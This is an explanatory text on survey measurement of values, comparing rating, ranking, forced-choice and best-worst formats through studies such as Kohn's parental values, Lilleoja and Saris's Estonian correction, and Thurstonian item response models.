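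Like Bradley–Terry scores, rankings have no zero point. A parent who considers obedience and curiosity both vital can give the same ranks as one who cares little about either. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) describes this as a limitation of all comparative judgments. With further assumptions, some later models of choice produce scores that researchers can compare between people.

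### How much of the agreement in ratings is method?

All 13 ratings correlated positively with one another, whatever their content. The working paper attributed both this and the strong correlation between self-direction and conformity to differential bias, meaning that some people rate more generously than others.

To remove the bias, the analysts replaced the two factors with their sum and their difference. If $S$ (self-direction) and $C$ (conformity) each have a variance of 1 and correlate at $r$, then

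$$\text{var}\left(\frac{S+C}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 1 + r, \qquad \text{var}\left(\frac{S-C}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 1 - r,$$

and the two combinations don't correlate with each other. With $r = .678$, the sum has 84% of the variance and the difference has 16%. The analysts treated the sum as bias and the difference as the counterpart of the ranking dimension. That was an assumption, since some parents may sincerely want a child to be both obedient and curious.

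The 1985 article instead handled the problem with a method factor that affects all the ratings equally and is unrelated to either value. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) report in *Satisficing* that the correlation between self-direction and conformity in this model was −.12. Their sample also included people without children, but the model probably explains most of the change from +.68 to −.12.

A simplified case shows how a model can have this effect. Suppose any two qualities of the same kind correlate at .40, and any two of different kinds at .30. If generous marking contributes an amount $m$ to every one of these correlations, the correlation between the two values is

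$$\phi = \frac{.30 - m}{.40 - m}.$$

With no method effect, $\phi$ is .75. It falls to .50 if $m$ is .20, to zero if $m$ is .30, and to −.25 if $m$ is .32. All four solutions fit equally well, and the correlated-methods model has the same problem. Real data give some information about $m$, but a small difference in its estimate can still change the sign of the relationship between two values.

### Which format is easier to predict

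The working paper also tested how well the parents' circumstances predicted their position on each dimension. The table gives the standardised effects on valuing self-direction over conformity. Asterisks mark effects larger than twice their standard error.

| | Rankings | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Education | .50* | .37* |
| Occupational prestige | .13* | .10 |
| Family income | .08 | .12 |
| White | .13* | .08 |
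| Protestant | −.16* | .13 |
| Catholic | −.11 | .13 |
| Variance explained | 44% | 27% |

Education had the strongest effect in both formats. The effects of religion changed sign between formats, though neither effect differed reliably from zero in the ratings. *The Measurement of Values for Children* concluded that it was difficult to reject rankings in favour of ratings, mainly because background explained more of the variance in the rankings.

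This comparison favored rankings from the start. Researchers knew that education and occupation predict parental values because earlier studies using rankings had found this. If ratings captured a different part of parents' values, one less related to social class, they would fail this test without being any less accurate.

The experiment also had each parent use only one format, so nobody can calculate the correlation between a parent's position in the ratings and the same parent's position in the rankings. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the validity diagonal is empty. Similar effects of education in both formats are only weak evidence that the positions correlate. Even if background predicted exactly the same thing in both formats, and explained 44% of the variance in one and 27% in the other, the correlation between the two dimensions could still be anything from about −.29 to +.98, depending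 on how the unexplained parts are related.

### People who rate everything alike

Krosnick and Alwin suspected that the discrepancy came from a minority of raters who avoided difficult choices. They called this satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough answer. In the 1980 ratings, 9.8% of respondents gave all 13 qualities the same score, and another 10.9% gave the same score to all but one or two. People with less education varied their scores less, as expected if they found the task hard. But parents varied their scores no more than people without children, which Krosnick and Alwin had not expected, since parents have had more reason to think about the subject.

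They then refitted the model with the method factor, each time dropping more of the people who differentiated least. The correlation between self-direction and conformity went from −.12 in the full sample to −.43 among the 58% who had given the same score to no more than eight qualities, and to −.47 after one more exclusion. The effect of education on self-direction also grew, from .15 to .35. Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, concluded that ratings resemble rankings once non-differentiating respondents are removed, and that ranking may be the better method.

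Two details weaken that conclusion. First, dropping the people who had rated everything the same hardly changed the correlation (−.121 before, −.123 after), presumably because the method factor had already accounted for them. The change came from dropping people who had made some distinctions. Second, selecting people this way can itself create a negative correlation. If two values are unrelated and normally distributed, and researchers keep only the half of the sample with the widest gap between them, the values will correlate at −.30 in that half. This selection would also increase the variance of both values by about 43%. Krosnick and Alwin found that the variances had not changed, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole result.

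Rankings have a similar problem, since a tired respondent can pick whatever comes first on the list. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) tested this in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, using a variant of Kohn's question in the 1984 survey. In their report on satisficing, they judged that it distorts conclusions from rankings less than those from ratings.

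### The same people in both formats

Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, found that ratings predicted people's attitudes and judgments better overall than rankings did. The same participants ranked and rated 42 values, gave their attitudes to 30 controversial issues and judged how acceptable 74 kinds of behaviour were. The researchers compared how well each format predicted 36 connections chosen for their meaning, such as the one between valuing honesty and condemning a dishonest act. Ratings also tended to do better among participants who differentiated little or moderately between values, the group whose ratings Krosnick and Alwin distrusted. If people gave equal ratings because they were careless, their ratings should have done worse than their forced rankings.

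One explanation is that many of these participants held several values equally important, so ranking forced them to invent an order. Ranking 42 values is also exhausting, and rankings might have done better with a shorter list. The choice of criterion probably mattered too, since whether someone condemns a lie may depend more on how much honesty matters to them than on whether they rank it above or below family security. Rankings did better on Kohn's question, which was about priorities.

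The choice between ratings and rankings reflects a disagreement about what a value is, which Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016), in *Two of a kind*, trace to two classic definitions. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined values as conceptions of the desirable, and a person can find many things desirable at once, so ratings suit this definition. The psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as a belief that one way of acting or living is preferable to its opposite, which calls for rankings. Political scientists have had a similar dispute about whether people who want economic and physical security care less about self-expression. Bean and Papadakis compared the two formats on that question, and Inglehart, in *Polarized Priorities or Flexible Alternatives*, praised their analysis but rejected a central part of their interpretation. According to *Ranking and Rating*, it is now widely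 accepted that factor analysis has a negativity bias with rankings and a positivity bias with ratings.

Moors and colleagues also ran the kind of study that the 1980 experiment lacked. About 5,500 members of a Dutch internet panel judged 17 aspects of a job, such as good pay and learning new skills, on two occasions at least two months apart. Some ranked both times, some rated both times, and the rest switched from ranking to rating or from rating to ranking. The groups that kept the same format show how much answers change between occasions without a change in format.

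The team looked for groups of people with similar priorities rather than for factors, using a model for ratings that adjusts for each person's tendency to rate everything high or low. Both formats produced an intrinsic group, who cared most about the work itself, and an extrinsic group, who cared most about things like pay, hours and job security. After correction for classification errors, only 3.5% to 3.9% of those who switched format moved between these two groups, compared with 5.8% of those who ranked twice and 1.3% of those who rated twice.

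This is better evidence of a shared trait than anything from the 1980 survey, but the two formats gave different results. The rankings produced a third group with social values, while the ratings produced a differently composed group focused on people and a group of non-differentiators. The extrinsic group put pay first when ranking, but behind pleasant colleagues, equal treatment and job security when rating. Moors and colleagues speculate that people may be reluctant to rate pay above everything else because it looks bad.

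The non-differentiators, people whose ratings had varied little, later spread across the three ranking groups in almost the same proportions as everyone else. Moors and colleagues infer that forcing them to choose does not bias the results, which is reasonable for the size of the groups. But the same pattern would appear whether these people had ordinary preferences that their ratings concealed or had no preferences and produced a typical mixture by chance. In the second case, their individual rankings would mean nothing.

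The same person can give different answers even in two comparative formats. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, used an American election survey in which people saw five political values in sets of three and picked the most and least important in each set. Some weeks later they ranked all five. The median correlation between a person's choices and their ranking was .70, but for 12% of people it was negative. About 30% made choices that could not be arranged in a complete order. Jacoby considers measurement error a likelier cause than real changes of mind. Researchers who find that an individual's ratings and rankings differ therefore need a baseline like the one in the Dutch study before they attribute the difference to the format.

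### Combining the formats

Some researchers have tried to get the benefits of both formats by having people compare the values before rating them. In the least-most procedure, respondents pick their most and least important values and then rate the whole list. In the rank-then-rate procedure, they rank the list before rating it. *Improving Value Ratings*, by Beatty, Martin and colleagues, examined rank-then-rate as a way to increase discrimination between values. In two experiments by marketing researchers, both procedures produced more differentiation and fewer scores clustered at the top of the scale than ratings alone. The least-most procedure also improved the fit of the factor model.

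More widely spread ratings are not necessarily more accurate, however. Ranking values first changes the ratings that follow. Moors and colleagues cite one study in which people gave lower ratings after ranking the same values, and another in which ranking first made both formats more reliable. Researchers who want two independent measurements should avoid this carry-over, which is why the Dutch team took theirs two months apart.

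*Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) tested a method in which people compare values in pairs instead of rating each one separately. The design leaves out some pairs to keep long lists manageable. In a survey experiment on the values of liberal democracy, the comparisons took longer than ratings with the same question stems, but they were more reliable and had higher construct validity, meaning that their relationships with other measures were closer to what theory predicts.

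## Schwartz's values in Estonia, corrected for the rating scale

For the American parents, the sign of the correlation between self-direction and conformity depended on how much of the agreement among ratings the analysts attributed to generous marking, and their data gave only weak evidence of that amount. In *Does Correction for Measurement Error Have an Effect on the Structure*, Lilleoja and Saris (2015) estimated the amount for a values questionnaire in Estonia from outside the survey, using a program that forecasts how strongly a question's format affects the answers.

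The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dominates current research on values. Schwartz, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. The theory has ten of them, arranged in a circle:

- openness to change: self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (excitement and novelty)
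- hedonism (pleasure), which lies between openness to change and self-enhancement
- self-enhancement: achievement (success by social standards) and power (status and control over people and resources)
- conservation: security, conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others) and tradition
- self-transcendence: benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature)

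Neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle serve similar goals, while values on opposite sides conflict. According to Schwartz, behaviour depends on the relative importance of values, because most actions serve some values and work against others. Going to church, for instance, may promote tradition and conformity but conflict with hedonism and stimulation. People who care a lot about independence should therefore tend to care less about obedience. Ratings can hide this opposition when some people rate all values generously, since they give high ratings to both.

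The Estonian survey of autumn 2008 used a probability sample of 1,240 people, of whom 776 spoke Estonian and 464 Russian. They answered the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, using the same scale for all 40 items. Earlier work on the data had divided Schwartz's ten values into 17 narrower ones, for example by separating wealth from power, and humility from tradition.

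### From observed to corrected correlations

The correction rests on the two equations of the true-score model. With all variables standardised,

$$y_i = r_i t_i + e_i, \qquad t_i = v_i f_i + m_i M.$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer to item $i$, and $t_i$ is the true score, the part of the answer that is free of random error $e_i$. The weight $r_i$ is the reliability coefficient, $v_i$ is the validity coefficient and $m_i$ is the method effect. The true score consists entirely of the value $f_i$ and a method factor $M$, which are uncorrelated, so $v_i^2 + m_i^2 = 1$.

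Substituting the second equation into the first gives $y_i = r_i v_i f_i + r_i m_i M + e_i$. Two items on the same scale can correlate because their values do or because they share $M$:

$$\rho(y_1,y_2) = r_1 v_1 v_2 r_2\,\rho(f_1,f_2) + r_1 m_1 m_2 r_2.$$

The term without $\rho(f_1,f_2)$ is there even if the two values are unrelated. Subtracting it and dividing by the weights on the trait part gives the corrected correlation:

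$$\rho(f_1,f_2) = \frac{\rho(y_1,y_2) - r_1 m_1 m_2 r_2}{r_1 v_1 v_2 r_2}.$$

For the Estonian speakers, the average reliability coefficient was .80, the validity coefficient .93 and the method effect .37. The method part is then .80² × .37², or .088, and the weight on the trait part is .80² × .93², or .553. This gives

$$\text{corrected} = \frac{\text{observed} - .088}{.553} = 1.807 \times \text{observed} - .158.$$

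The table compares this average formula with the results that Lilleoja and Saris report, for which they used separate coefficients for each item.

| Portraits | Observed | Average formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants admiration / wants great success | .57 | .87 | .86 |
| Is creative / wants equal treatment for all | .18 | .17 | .15 |
| Is ambitious / is humble and modest | −.28 | −.66 | −.68 |

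The correction leaves a correlation of .196 unchanged, raises anything higher and lowers anything lower. An observed correlation of zero becomes −.16, so two portraits that looked unrelated now look mildly opposed. The formula for the Russian speakers, 1.725 × observed − .139, has nearly the same effect.

### What the correction changed

Lilleoja and Saris next fitted factor models to the corrected correlations to see how the values were related. Among the Estonian speakers, almost all the correlations between values fell, even though item correlations above .2 had risen. In a simplified case, if items for the same value correlate at .50 and items for two different values at .30, the values correlate at .30/.50, or .60. The correction raises the item correlations to .745 and .384, which lowers the correlation between the values to .52. The factor model had already allowed for random error,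 so only subtracting the method part changes the correlations between values.

Correlations between opposed values fell the most. The correlation between humility and autonomy of thought, one of the two parts of self-direction, went from −.16 to −.59. The items for both values stayed the same, so the correction was probably the main reason for the drop.

Removing the rating scale's effect can't explain some of the other changes. Power and achievement correlated at .94 before the correction, which made them almost impossible to tell apart, and at .75 after it. But if the items within each value correlate at about .40, subtracting .088 from the correlations between items lowers .94 only to .92. The researchers had also dropped an item from each value, leaving power with only one, and they acknowledge that such changes contributed.

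The same complication affects the circle. Lilleoja and Saris drew it using multidimensional scaling, which places closely related values near each other on a map. On the individualistic side, the Estonian speakers' order before the correction was stimulation, autonomy of action, autonomy of thought, hedonism, power, achievement and wealth. Afterwards, stimulation lay between hedonism and achievement, and power was next to wealth. The researchers judged that this order fits the theory. It is closer than before, although Schwartz puts stimulation between self-direction and hedonism. However, the items for stimulation and power had also changed (for stimulation, an item about trying new things replaced one about risk and adventure), so the new order may be due as much to the choice of items as to the correction.

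The factor models had more apparent misspecifications after the correction. Lilleoja and Saris attribute this to the higher correlations, which make tests of fit more sensitive.

They also tested whether the items worked alike in the two language groups. An earlier analysis of the same survey had found no item whose link to its value differed between Estonian and Russian speakers, but after the correction there were seven. At least two of these differences can be traced to the translations. The Estonian version of one portrait is about enjoying every moment of life, while the Russian version is about having a good life in general. In another portrait, about surprises and an exciting life, the Estonian version adds a phrase about looking for new activities. Cultural differences may explain the results for an item about religion and one about respect for parents and older people. Fewer than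 a third of Estonians describe themselves as religious or inclined to belief, compared with more than two-thirds of Russian speakers.

Lilleoja and Saris conclude that measurement error had hidden real differences in how the groups understood the questions. That is plausible, since random error shrinks differences between groups. But the coefficients for the two groups were almost identical, so the correction removed hardly any difference in how they used the scale. Mostly it multiplied the existing differences in correlation, including those due to chance, by about 1.8, while the researchers' threshold for a notable misspecification stayed at .1. The earlier model also left out the item about religion, so that item could not have failed the earlier test.

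### Forecasting the coefficients

Each respondent rated each portrait once, in one format, so the survey data were not enough to estimate any item's reliability, validity or method effect. The coefficients came from the Survey Quality Predictor (SQP), a free program. A user codes a question's characteristics, including its topic, its wording, the number and labelling of the answer options, and whether an interviewer reads it out. The program then predicts the coefficients from the results of multitrait-multimethod experiments on other questions. Version 2.1, which was used for Estonia, drew on 3,726 questions, according to GESIS, the German research institute that now runs the program.

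The program predicts nearly the same reliability for all 40 portraits because they differ so little in the features it uses. For the Estonian speakers, the predicted coefficients are between .79 and .82. A badly translated portrait gets about the same prediction as a well-translated one. The European Social Survey's *SQP Users Manual* (2023) accordingly distinguishes these predictions from estimates taken directly from an experiment.

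Many of the experiments were part of the European Social Survey, which runs in dozens of countries. The usual design has three questions, each asked with three different scales. As the European Social Survey (2023) explains, Saris, Satorra and Coenders proposed a split-ballot design in 2004 to reduce the burden on respondents and the effects of memory. Researchers randomly divide respondents into groups and give each group only some of the versions.

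In the two-group form, one group might answer scales A and B and the other A and C. Nobody answers both B and C, so 9 of the 45 variances and covariances are missing. *The Pooled Data Approach for the Estimation of Split-Ballot Multitrait–Multimethod Experiments* (Saris and Satorra, 2018) reports that this design often produced no solution or an impossible one, and proposes pooling data to fix this. A three-group design avoids the gap by having the groups answer A and B, B and C, and C and A.

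Each person still answers every question twice within one survey, typically about 20 minutes apart. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) tested whether that is long enough for people to forget their first answer. The researchers asked people, mostly students, to reproduce an answer they had given on average 127 questions earlier. About 60% could, and the researchers attributed 17% to memory rather than to chance or a stable opinion. Longer intervals, of up to half an hour, made no difference. An earlier Dutch study had estimated that memory effects disappear after 24 minutes if the questions in between are on similar topics, and after 80 minutes if they are not.

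In the split-ballot experiments, the scale changes the second time people answer, which makes it harder to copy the earlier answer. Revilla, Höhne and Rettig (2022), in *Differences in measurement quality depending on recall*, ran a three-group experiment on trust in institutions with 4,401 members of a German internet panel. To estimate the effect of memory, they compared people who said they remembered their first answer with people who said they didn't. On an 11-point scale, 63.1% of those who said they remembered reproduced their answer correctly, compared with 47.8% of those who said they didn't, a difference of about 15 percentage points. On a 9-point scale where people typed in a number, the difference was 3.7 points.

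If people repeat remembered answers, their answers to different versions of a question agree too closely and researchers overestimate the question's quality, so a correction based on that estimate would be too small. Revilla and colleagues found no clear sign of such an overestimate. Quality varied between people with good and poor recall, but in no consistent direction, and the two groups also differed in other ways.

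Like the correlated uniqueness model, the true-score analysis also assumes that the method effects of different scales are unrelated, and this assumption probably matters more. A habit of marking generously on every scale then counts as part of the trait, which would also make the correction too small.

### What version 3.0 changed

GESIS released SQP 3.0 in 2022. *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions* (Felderer, Repke and colleagues, 2026) describes its data and new prediction model. The database now has 6,218 items from more than 600 experiments, with estimates based on the pooling approach. The program still predicts with a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. The strongest predictors are a question's topic and the kind of judgment it asks for. SQP 3.0 covers 28 languages and 33 countries, according to GESIS's *Coding Instructions for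 SQP 3.0* (2026).

The new model explains 82% of the variance in reliability and 84% in validity, compared with 65% and 84% for version 2. But the new figures come from questions that Felderer and colleagues used to train the model. On questions held back from training, the mean squared error was about .0046 for each coefficient, a typical error of about .07. The model's predictions are also far too high for some of the worst questions. Most of the experiments came from the European Social Survey and covered subjects such as social trust and life satisfaction, so it is unclear how well the predictions apply to other topics. A developer could not simply rely on the model's predictions for a task that involves rating chatbot outputs.

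A high validity coefficient also does not mean that a question measures the right thing. In this model, validity is only the share of the true score that does not come from the method, and the program does not assess what a question means. GESIS still lists correction for measurement error as one of the program's uses, while Felderer and colleagues say more cautiously that the predictions could potentially be used for this.

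### Does agreement with the theory support the correction?

Lilleoja and Saris present the clearer opposition between values as further support for the theory. This agreement with the theory doesn't show that the correction was right, because the formula would increase the contrast between high and low correlations in any set of ratings. Suppose two values are unrelated and the shared scale has no effect. Their items correlate at zero, but the formula still subtracts .088 for a method effect, and the corrected correlation is −.16. Because the theory predicts opposition, this error would look like evidence that the correction worked.

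The size of the opposition also depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose the reliability coefficient stays at .80 and the validity coefficient changes by .04 in either direction, which is well within the typical error of version 3.0. The corrected value of the observed .57 hardly changes, at .88 with a validity coefficient of .97 and .86 with one of .89. The corrected value of the observed −.28 changes much more, from −.53 to −.81 for the same two coefficients. With 40 items in the same format, an error in the forecast would probably affect all of them in the same way, so averaging over items would not remove it.

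The researchers' choices during the analysis also brought the results closer to the theory. They added links between items where these made theoretical sense, as many as 51 in one of the larger models.

Relations with variables outside the questionnaire are a better test, and these gave mixed results. Lilleoja and Saris had expected people who value tradition, humility and power to place themselves on the political right. Instead, they leaned left in the raw data and further left after the correction, with the correlation for tradition going from −.124 to −.221. The correction thus strengthened this unexpected pattern as well as the expected ones. The researchers suggest that Estonia's unusual party system may explain the lean to the left.

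The number of values significantly related to left–right position rose from 3 to 13 out of 17 after the correction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Political position was on a different scale from the portraits, so there was no shared method effect to subtract, and the correction only divided each correlation by a constant. This enlarges the correlation and its sampling error by the same factor, so significance should barely change. The jump suggests that the tests treated the corrected correlations as ordinary observed ones.

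A split-ballot experiment on the portraits, in both languages, would directly test whether the method effect is near .37 without relying on Schwartz's theory. Another approach is to have respondents compare values instead of rating them, so that generous marking cannot affect the scores.

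## A values questionnaire built on forced choices

A German questionnaire about values at work takes this approach. In *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, Merk, Schlotz and Falter (2017) describe 20 blocks of seven statements, which respondents put in order without ties. The statements follow a theory by the psychologist Clare Graves, and each block has one for each of seven value systems:

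- Preserving (tradition and cohesion)
- Doing (power and quick decisions)
- Complying (rules and duty)
- Achieving (personal success)
- Harmonizing (consensus and collaboration)
- Understanding (knowledge and theory)
- Sustaining (social responsibility)

One block begins "I love tasks where I…", and its options include carrying on traditions, working closely with others and developing one's own theoretical concepts. Ten blocks open positively like this, and the other ten open negatively, with phrases such as "I hate", so a high rank in them counts against the value.

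Nobody can rank all seven statements first, so generous marking has no effect. But adding up the ranks produces ipsative scores, as with the American parents, and the seven scores will correlate at about −.17 on average whatever people value. Merk and colleagues instead fitted a Thurstonian item response theory model to the rankings of 1,217 professionals and students so that they could compare people with one another.

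### From a ranking to pairwise choices

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, built the model on work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone from the 1920s. Thurstone assumed that every option has a hidden utility for a person at the moment of comparison, and that the person picks the option with the highest utility. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares add that the utility of option $i$ depends on a trait $\eta_a$, such as how much the person values teamwork:

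$$t_i = \mu_i + \lambda_i\,\eta_a + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the option's average appeal, $\lambda_i$ is its loading on the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the utility, with variance $\psi_i^2$. A person prefers $i$ to $k$ if $t_i - t_k$ is positive. Researchers see only the sign of this difference, not its size.

Suppose Ana gets a shortened block with three options and ranks teamwork first, theory second and tradition third. Her ranking gives three pairwise outcomes, each coded 1 if the first option in the pair ranks higher and 0 if the second does.

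| Pair | Code | Traits involved |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition or teamwork | 0 | Preserving, Harmonizing |
| Tradition or theory | 0 | Preserving, Understanding |
| Teamwork or theory | 1 | Harmonizing, Understanding |

Three such codes could form eight patterns, but a ranking allows only six, because someone who puts teamwork above theory and theory above tradition has also put teamwork above tradition. A full block of seven options gives 21 pairwise outcomes, and the whole questionnaire gives 420.

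If the $\varepsilon$ terms follow a normal distribution, the chance of preferring $i$ to $k$ is

$$P(i > k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_k + \lambda_i\eta_a - \lambda_k\eta_b}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2 + \psi_k^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Suppose the three options are equally popular, with loadings of .8 and error variances of .36. Ana is one standard deviation above average on Harmonizing, average on Understanding and one below average on Preserving. She then has an 83% chance of preferring teamwork to theory, the same chance of preferring theory to tradition, and a 97% chance of preferring teamwork to tradition. In practice the calculation runs the other way. A program looks for the loadings and trait correlations that best explain everyone's choices, and for each person's position on the traits.

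The Bradley–Terry model has the same form, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one and $r_i - r_k$ in place of the fraction. The two curves are almost identical after rescaling. The models differ more in how they treat disagreement. A standard reward model gives each output one score for all raters, so it treats disagreement between Ana and Ben as noise. In the Thurstonian model, an option's utility varies with the person's values, so their disagreement is evidence of what each cares about.

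### When the scores show more than an order

Both models use only differences, so absolute levels are hard to estimate with either. If Ben is one standard deviation above Ana on all three values and the loadings are equal, he is exactly as likely as she is to prefer each option.

Unequal loadings help a little. Statements that point in opposite directions help much more. If a block pairs tradition with a statement about disliking teamwork, which has a loading of −.8, the difference in expected utility is

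$$.8\,\eta_P - (-.8\,\eta_H) = .8\,(\eta_P + \eta_H).$$

This choice depends on the sum of the two values, so it shows whether the person is high or low on both together.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares measured the effect with simulated respondents, whose true scores they knew. With two unrelated traits and statements that all pointed in the same direction, the estimated scores correlated only about .6 with the true ones, and doubling the number of statements hardly helped. With mixed directions, the correlation was about .87, or .92 with twice as many statements. Measuring more traits also helps, because each trait is then more likely to be compared with a close competitor. With five traits and statements in blocks of three, the correlations were .86 when the statements pointed in the same direction and .93 when the directions were mixed.

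The German questionnaire never mixes positive and negative items within a block. Its negative blocks don't solve the problem, because choosing which of two things one hates more still depends on the difference between them. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that the design is not optimal but consider their scores largely free of ipsativity. The average correlation between the seven scores rose from −.17 to −.09. People's averages across the seven scores, which are nearly constant under simple scoring, ranged from −.80 to .85.

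The wider range doesn't show that the averages are correct. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, checked this with simulated respondents. When the statements in a block pointed the same way, the correlation between people's true and estimated averages never exceeded .85, even with 30 traits and unusually high loadings, and it was low when the traits were unrelated. The model seems to rely mostly on the correlations between traits, in effect estimating how much a person cares overall from the pattern of their preferences.

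The scores were also imprecise. With 30 traits, 1,000 respondents and loadings typical of real questionnaires, the 95% interval around an average person's score still covered 63% of the population.

Merk and colleagues report reliabilities of .74 to .84 from simulations based on their fitted model, and of .77 to .90 for 72 students who took the test again about 15 weeks later. These figures are good, but the retest reliability is little evidence that the model estimates people's levels correctly. Someone who ranks the statements in the same order both times will get similar scores even if the model has their level wrong.

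### Ranked values compared with rated ones

To build a multitrait-multimethod matrix, Merk and colleagues had 102 students also complete the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks people to rate 57 values as guiding principles in their lives. The table shows how each value system correlated with its nearest counterpart in Schwartz's theory. The last column gives the highest correlation between either of the two and a non-matching value in the other format.

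| Ranked | Rated | Correlation | Highest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustaining | Universalism | .57 | .29 |
| Achieving | Achievement | .54 | .53 |
| Understanding | Self-direction | .41 | .16 |
| Doing | Power | .40 | .53 |
| Harmonizing | Benevolence | .34 | .29 |
| Complying | Conformity | .32 | .28 |
| Complying | Security | .25 | .28 |
| Preserving | Tradition | .15 | .28 |

All the correlations except the one for Preserving differ reliably from zero. Sustaining and Understanding are also clearly distinct from other values. Rated power correlates more strongly with Achieving than with Doing, which violates Campbell and Fiske's second criterion. This may be because Schwartz counts status as part of power, while Graves placed it with achievement. The matrix therefore compares two theories as well as two formats, and a low correlation could be due to either. Random error lowers the correlations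 further, because some of the rated scales had reliabilities below .60.

The third criterion, the comparison with different traits in the same format, was not met in 29 of 104 cases, 24 of them among the ratings. For example, rated conformity and security correlated at .65. On average, the eight rated values correlated with one another at about +.27, and the seven ranked value systems at −.09.

Generous marking and ranking would each produce such a gap. Ranking lowers correlations, which makes the third criterion easier to pass. The matrix doesn't show how much each format contributes.

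Evidence from outside the questionnaires partly avoids this problem. Among 402 employees, research staff scored higher on Understanding than sales or personnel staff, and department explained 18% of the variance. As predicted, sales staff scored highest on Achieving and personnel staff on Harmonizing, but department explained only 4% of the variance on those scales.

### Do other comparisons reproduce Schwartz's circle?

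In best–worst scaling, people see small sets of values and pick the most and least important in each. A value's score is the number of times a person picks it as most important minus the number of times they pick it as least important, all divided by the number of times it appears. Lee, Soutar and Louviere, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, randomly assigned members of an Australian internet panel to this task (404 people) or to the Schwartz Value Survey (202).

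Benevolence came first and power last in both the ratings and the best–worst scores. But four of the ten values had the same average rating, 4.36, while the best–worst scores were more spread out. The order of the values around the circle correlated with Schwartz's theory at .99 for best–worst scaling and .73 for the ratings. The format may not explain all of this difference, since the best–worst task used only three items per value, chosen because earlier studies had usually found them in the right part of the circle.

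The team also looked at how often people reported 20 kinds of behaviour, each linked to one value. The raw ratings produced 86 significant correlations between a value and a behaviour linked to a different value. Best–worst scaling reduced these to 28. Controlling for each person's average in the raw ratings reduced them to 20, so researchers can get much the same benefit from ordinary ratings. Lee and colleagues argue that best–worst scaling does this without losing information. But like a ranking, it doesn't record how much people care about the values overall.

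Lee, Sneddon and colleagues (2019), in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*, applied best–worst scaling to a later version of the theory with 19 narrower values. The ratings behind that version came from 6,059 people in 10 countries but were all collected with one questionnaire (*Refining the theory of basic individual values*). Lee and colleagues' three best–worst studies, with 784, 439 and 383 people, also supported the theory's circular arrangement of values. The third compared best–worst scores with ratings and behaviour, and found convergent and discriminant validity.

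Paired comparisons gave a similar result. Researchers who use Schwartz's ratings often subtract each person's average rating, assuming that what remains is each value's relative importance. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues (2015), in *On the relative importance of personal values*, tested this assumption by having people in Germany, Brazil, Spain and Israel both rate values and compare them directly on a computer. Both formats supported Schwartz's circular structure. The survey experiment in *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* was about liberal democracy, so it doesn't test that structure.

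As with Kohn's dimension, the format doesn't determine which values are opposite each other. The repeated appearance of the same circle is therefore good evidence that ratings and comparisons share a structure, but weaker evidence that they give similar results for any one person.

### The same statements, rated and then chosen

Personality researchers have tested more directly whether the two formats agree about individuals. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares gave 438 British volunteers 60 statements in blocks of three. For each block, the volunteers rated the three statements on a five-point scale, then immediately picked the one most like them and the one least like them. This is close to a crossed design, because the same people judged the same statements in both formats.

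Trait scores from the two formats correlated from .69 for agreeableness to .82 for extraversion. Reliabilities were about .1 lower for the choices than for the ratings, and correcting for random error in both formats would raise the lowest of these correlations to at least .86. The real agreement is probably lower than that, because people could remember their ratings when they chose.

Agreeableness and openness correlated at .41 in the ratings but only .15 in the choices. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares suggest that some people inflated their ratings on both traits because both sound attractive. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples, also found meaningfully lower correlations between traits in forced-choice scores than in ratings when it compared matched samples. The size of the difference varied considerably between tests, so a developer can't apply a standard correction.

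Lower correlations between traits have not consistently led to better predictions. In the studies that Schulte and colleagues reviewed, forced-choice scores usually predicted other measures about as well as ratings did, or somewhat worse. Most of these measures were also ratings, which gave the rating format an advantage. In a study of workplace feedback that used a forced-choice measure as the criterion, forced-choice scores predicted it better than ratings did. But ratings did equally well once the researchers added a factor for each rater's bias, so modeling bias statistically can sometimes work as well as changing the format.

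### Faking and the choice of competitors

Test developers became interested in forced choice largely because job applicants exaggerate their good qualities. In *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, Cao and Drasgow (2019) found that forced-choice scores were only 0.06 standard deviations higher when people had a reason to impress. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, doubt that figure. More than 120,000 of the participants came from one study, in which the supposedly honest group took the test alongside other tests that counted towards selection, and so may have had the same reason to impress as the comparison group.

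Martínez and Salgado combined 82 samples totaling 106,266 people. They too concluded that forced choice resists faking, but they found much larger faking effects. For conscientiousness, faking raised scores by 1.27 standard deviations in fully ipsative tests and by 0.49 in partly ipsative ones, where the total can vary between people. Faking was stronger in experiments than among real applicants. One earlier meta-analysis they cite found increases of 0.40 and 0.58 for forced choice in two types of experiment, while another found increases of 0.50 and 0.70 for ratings.

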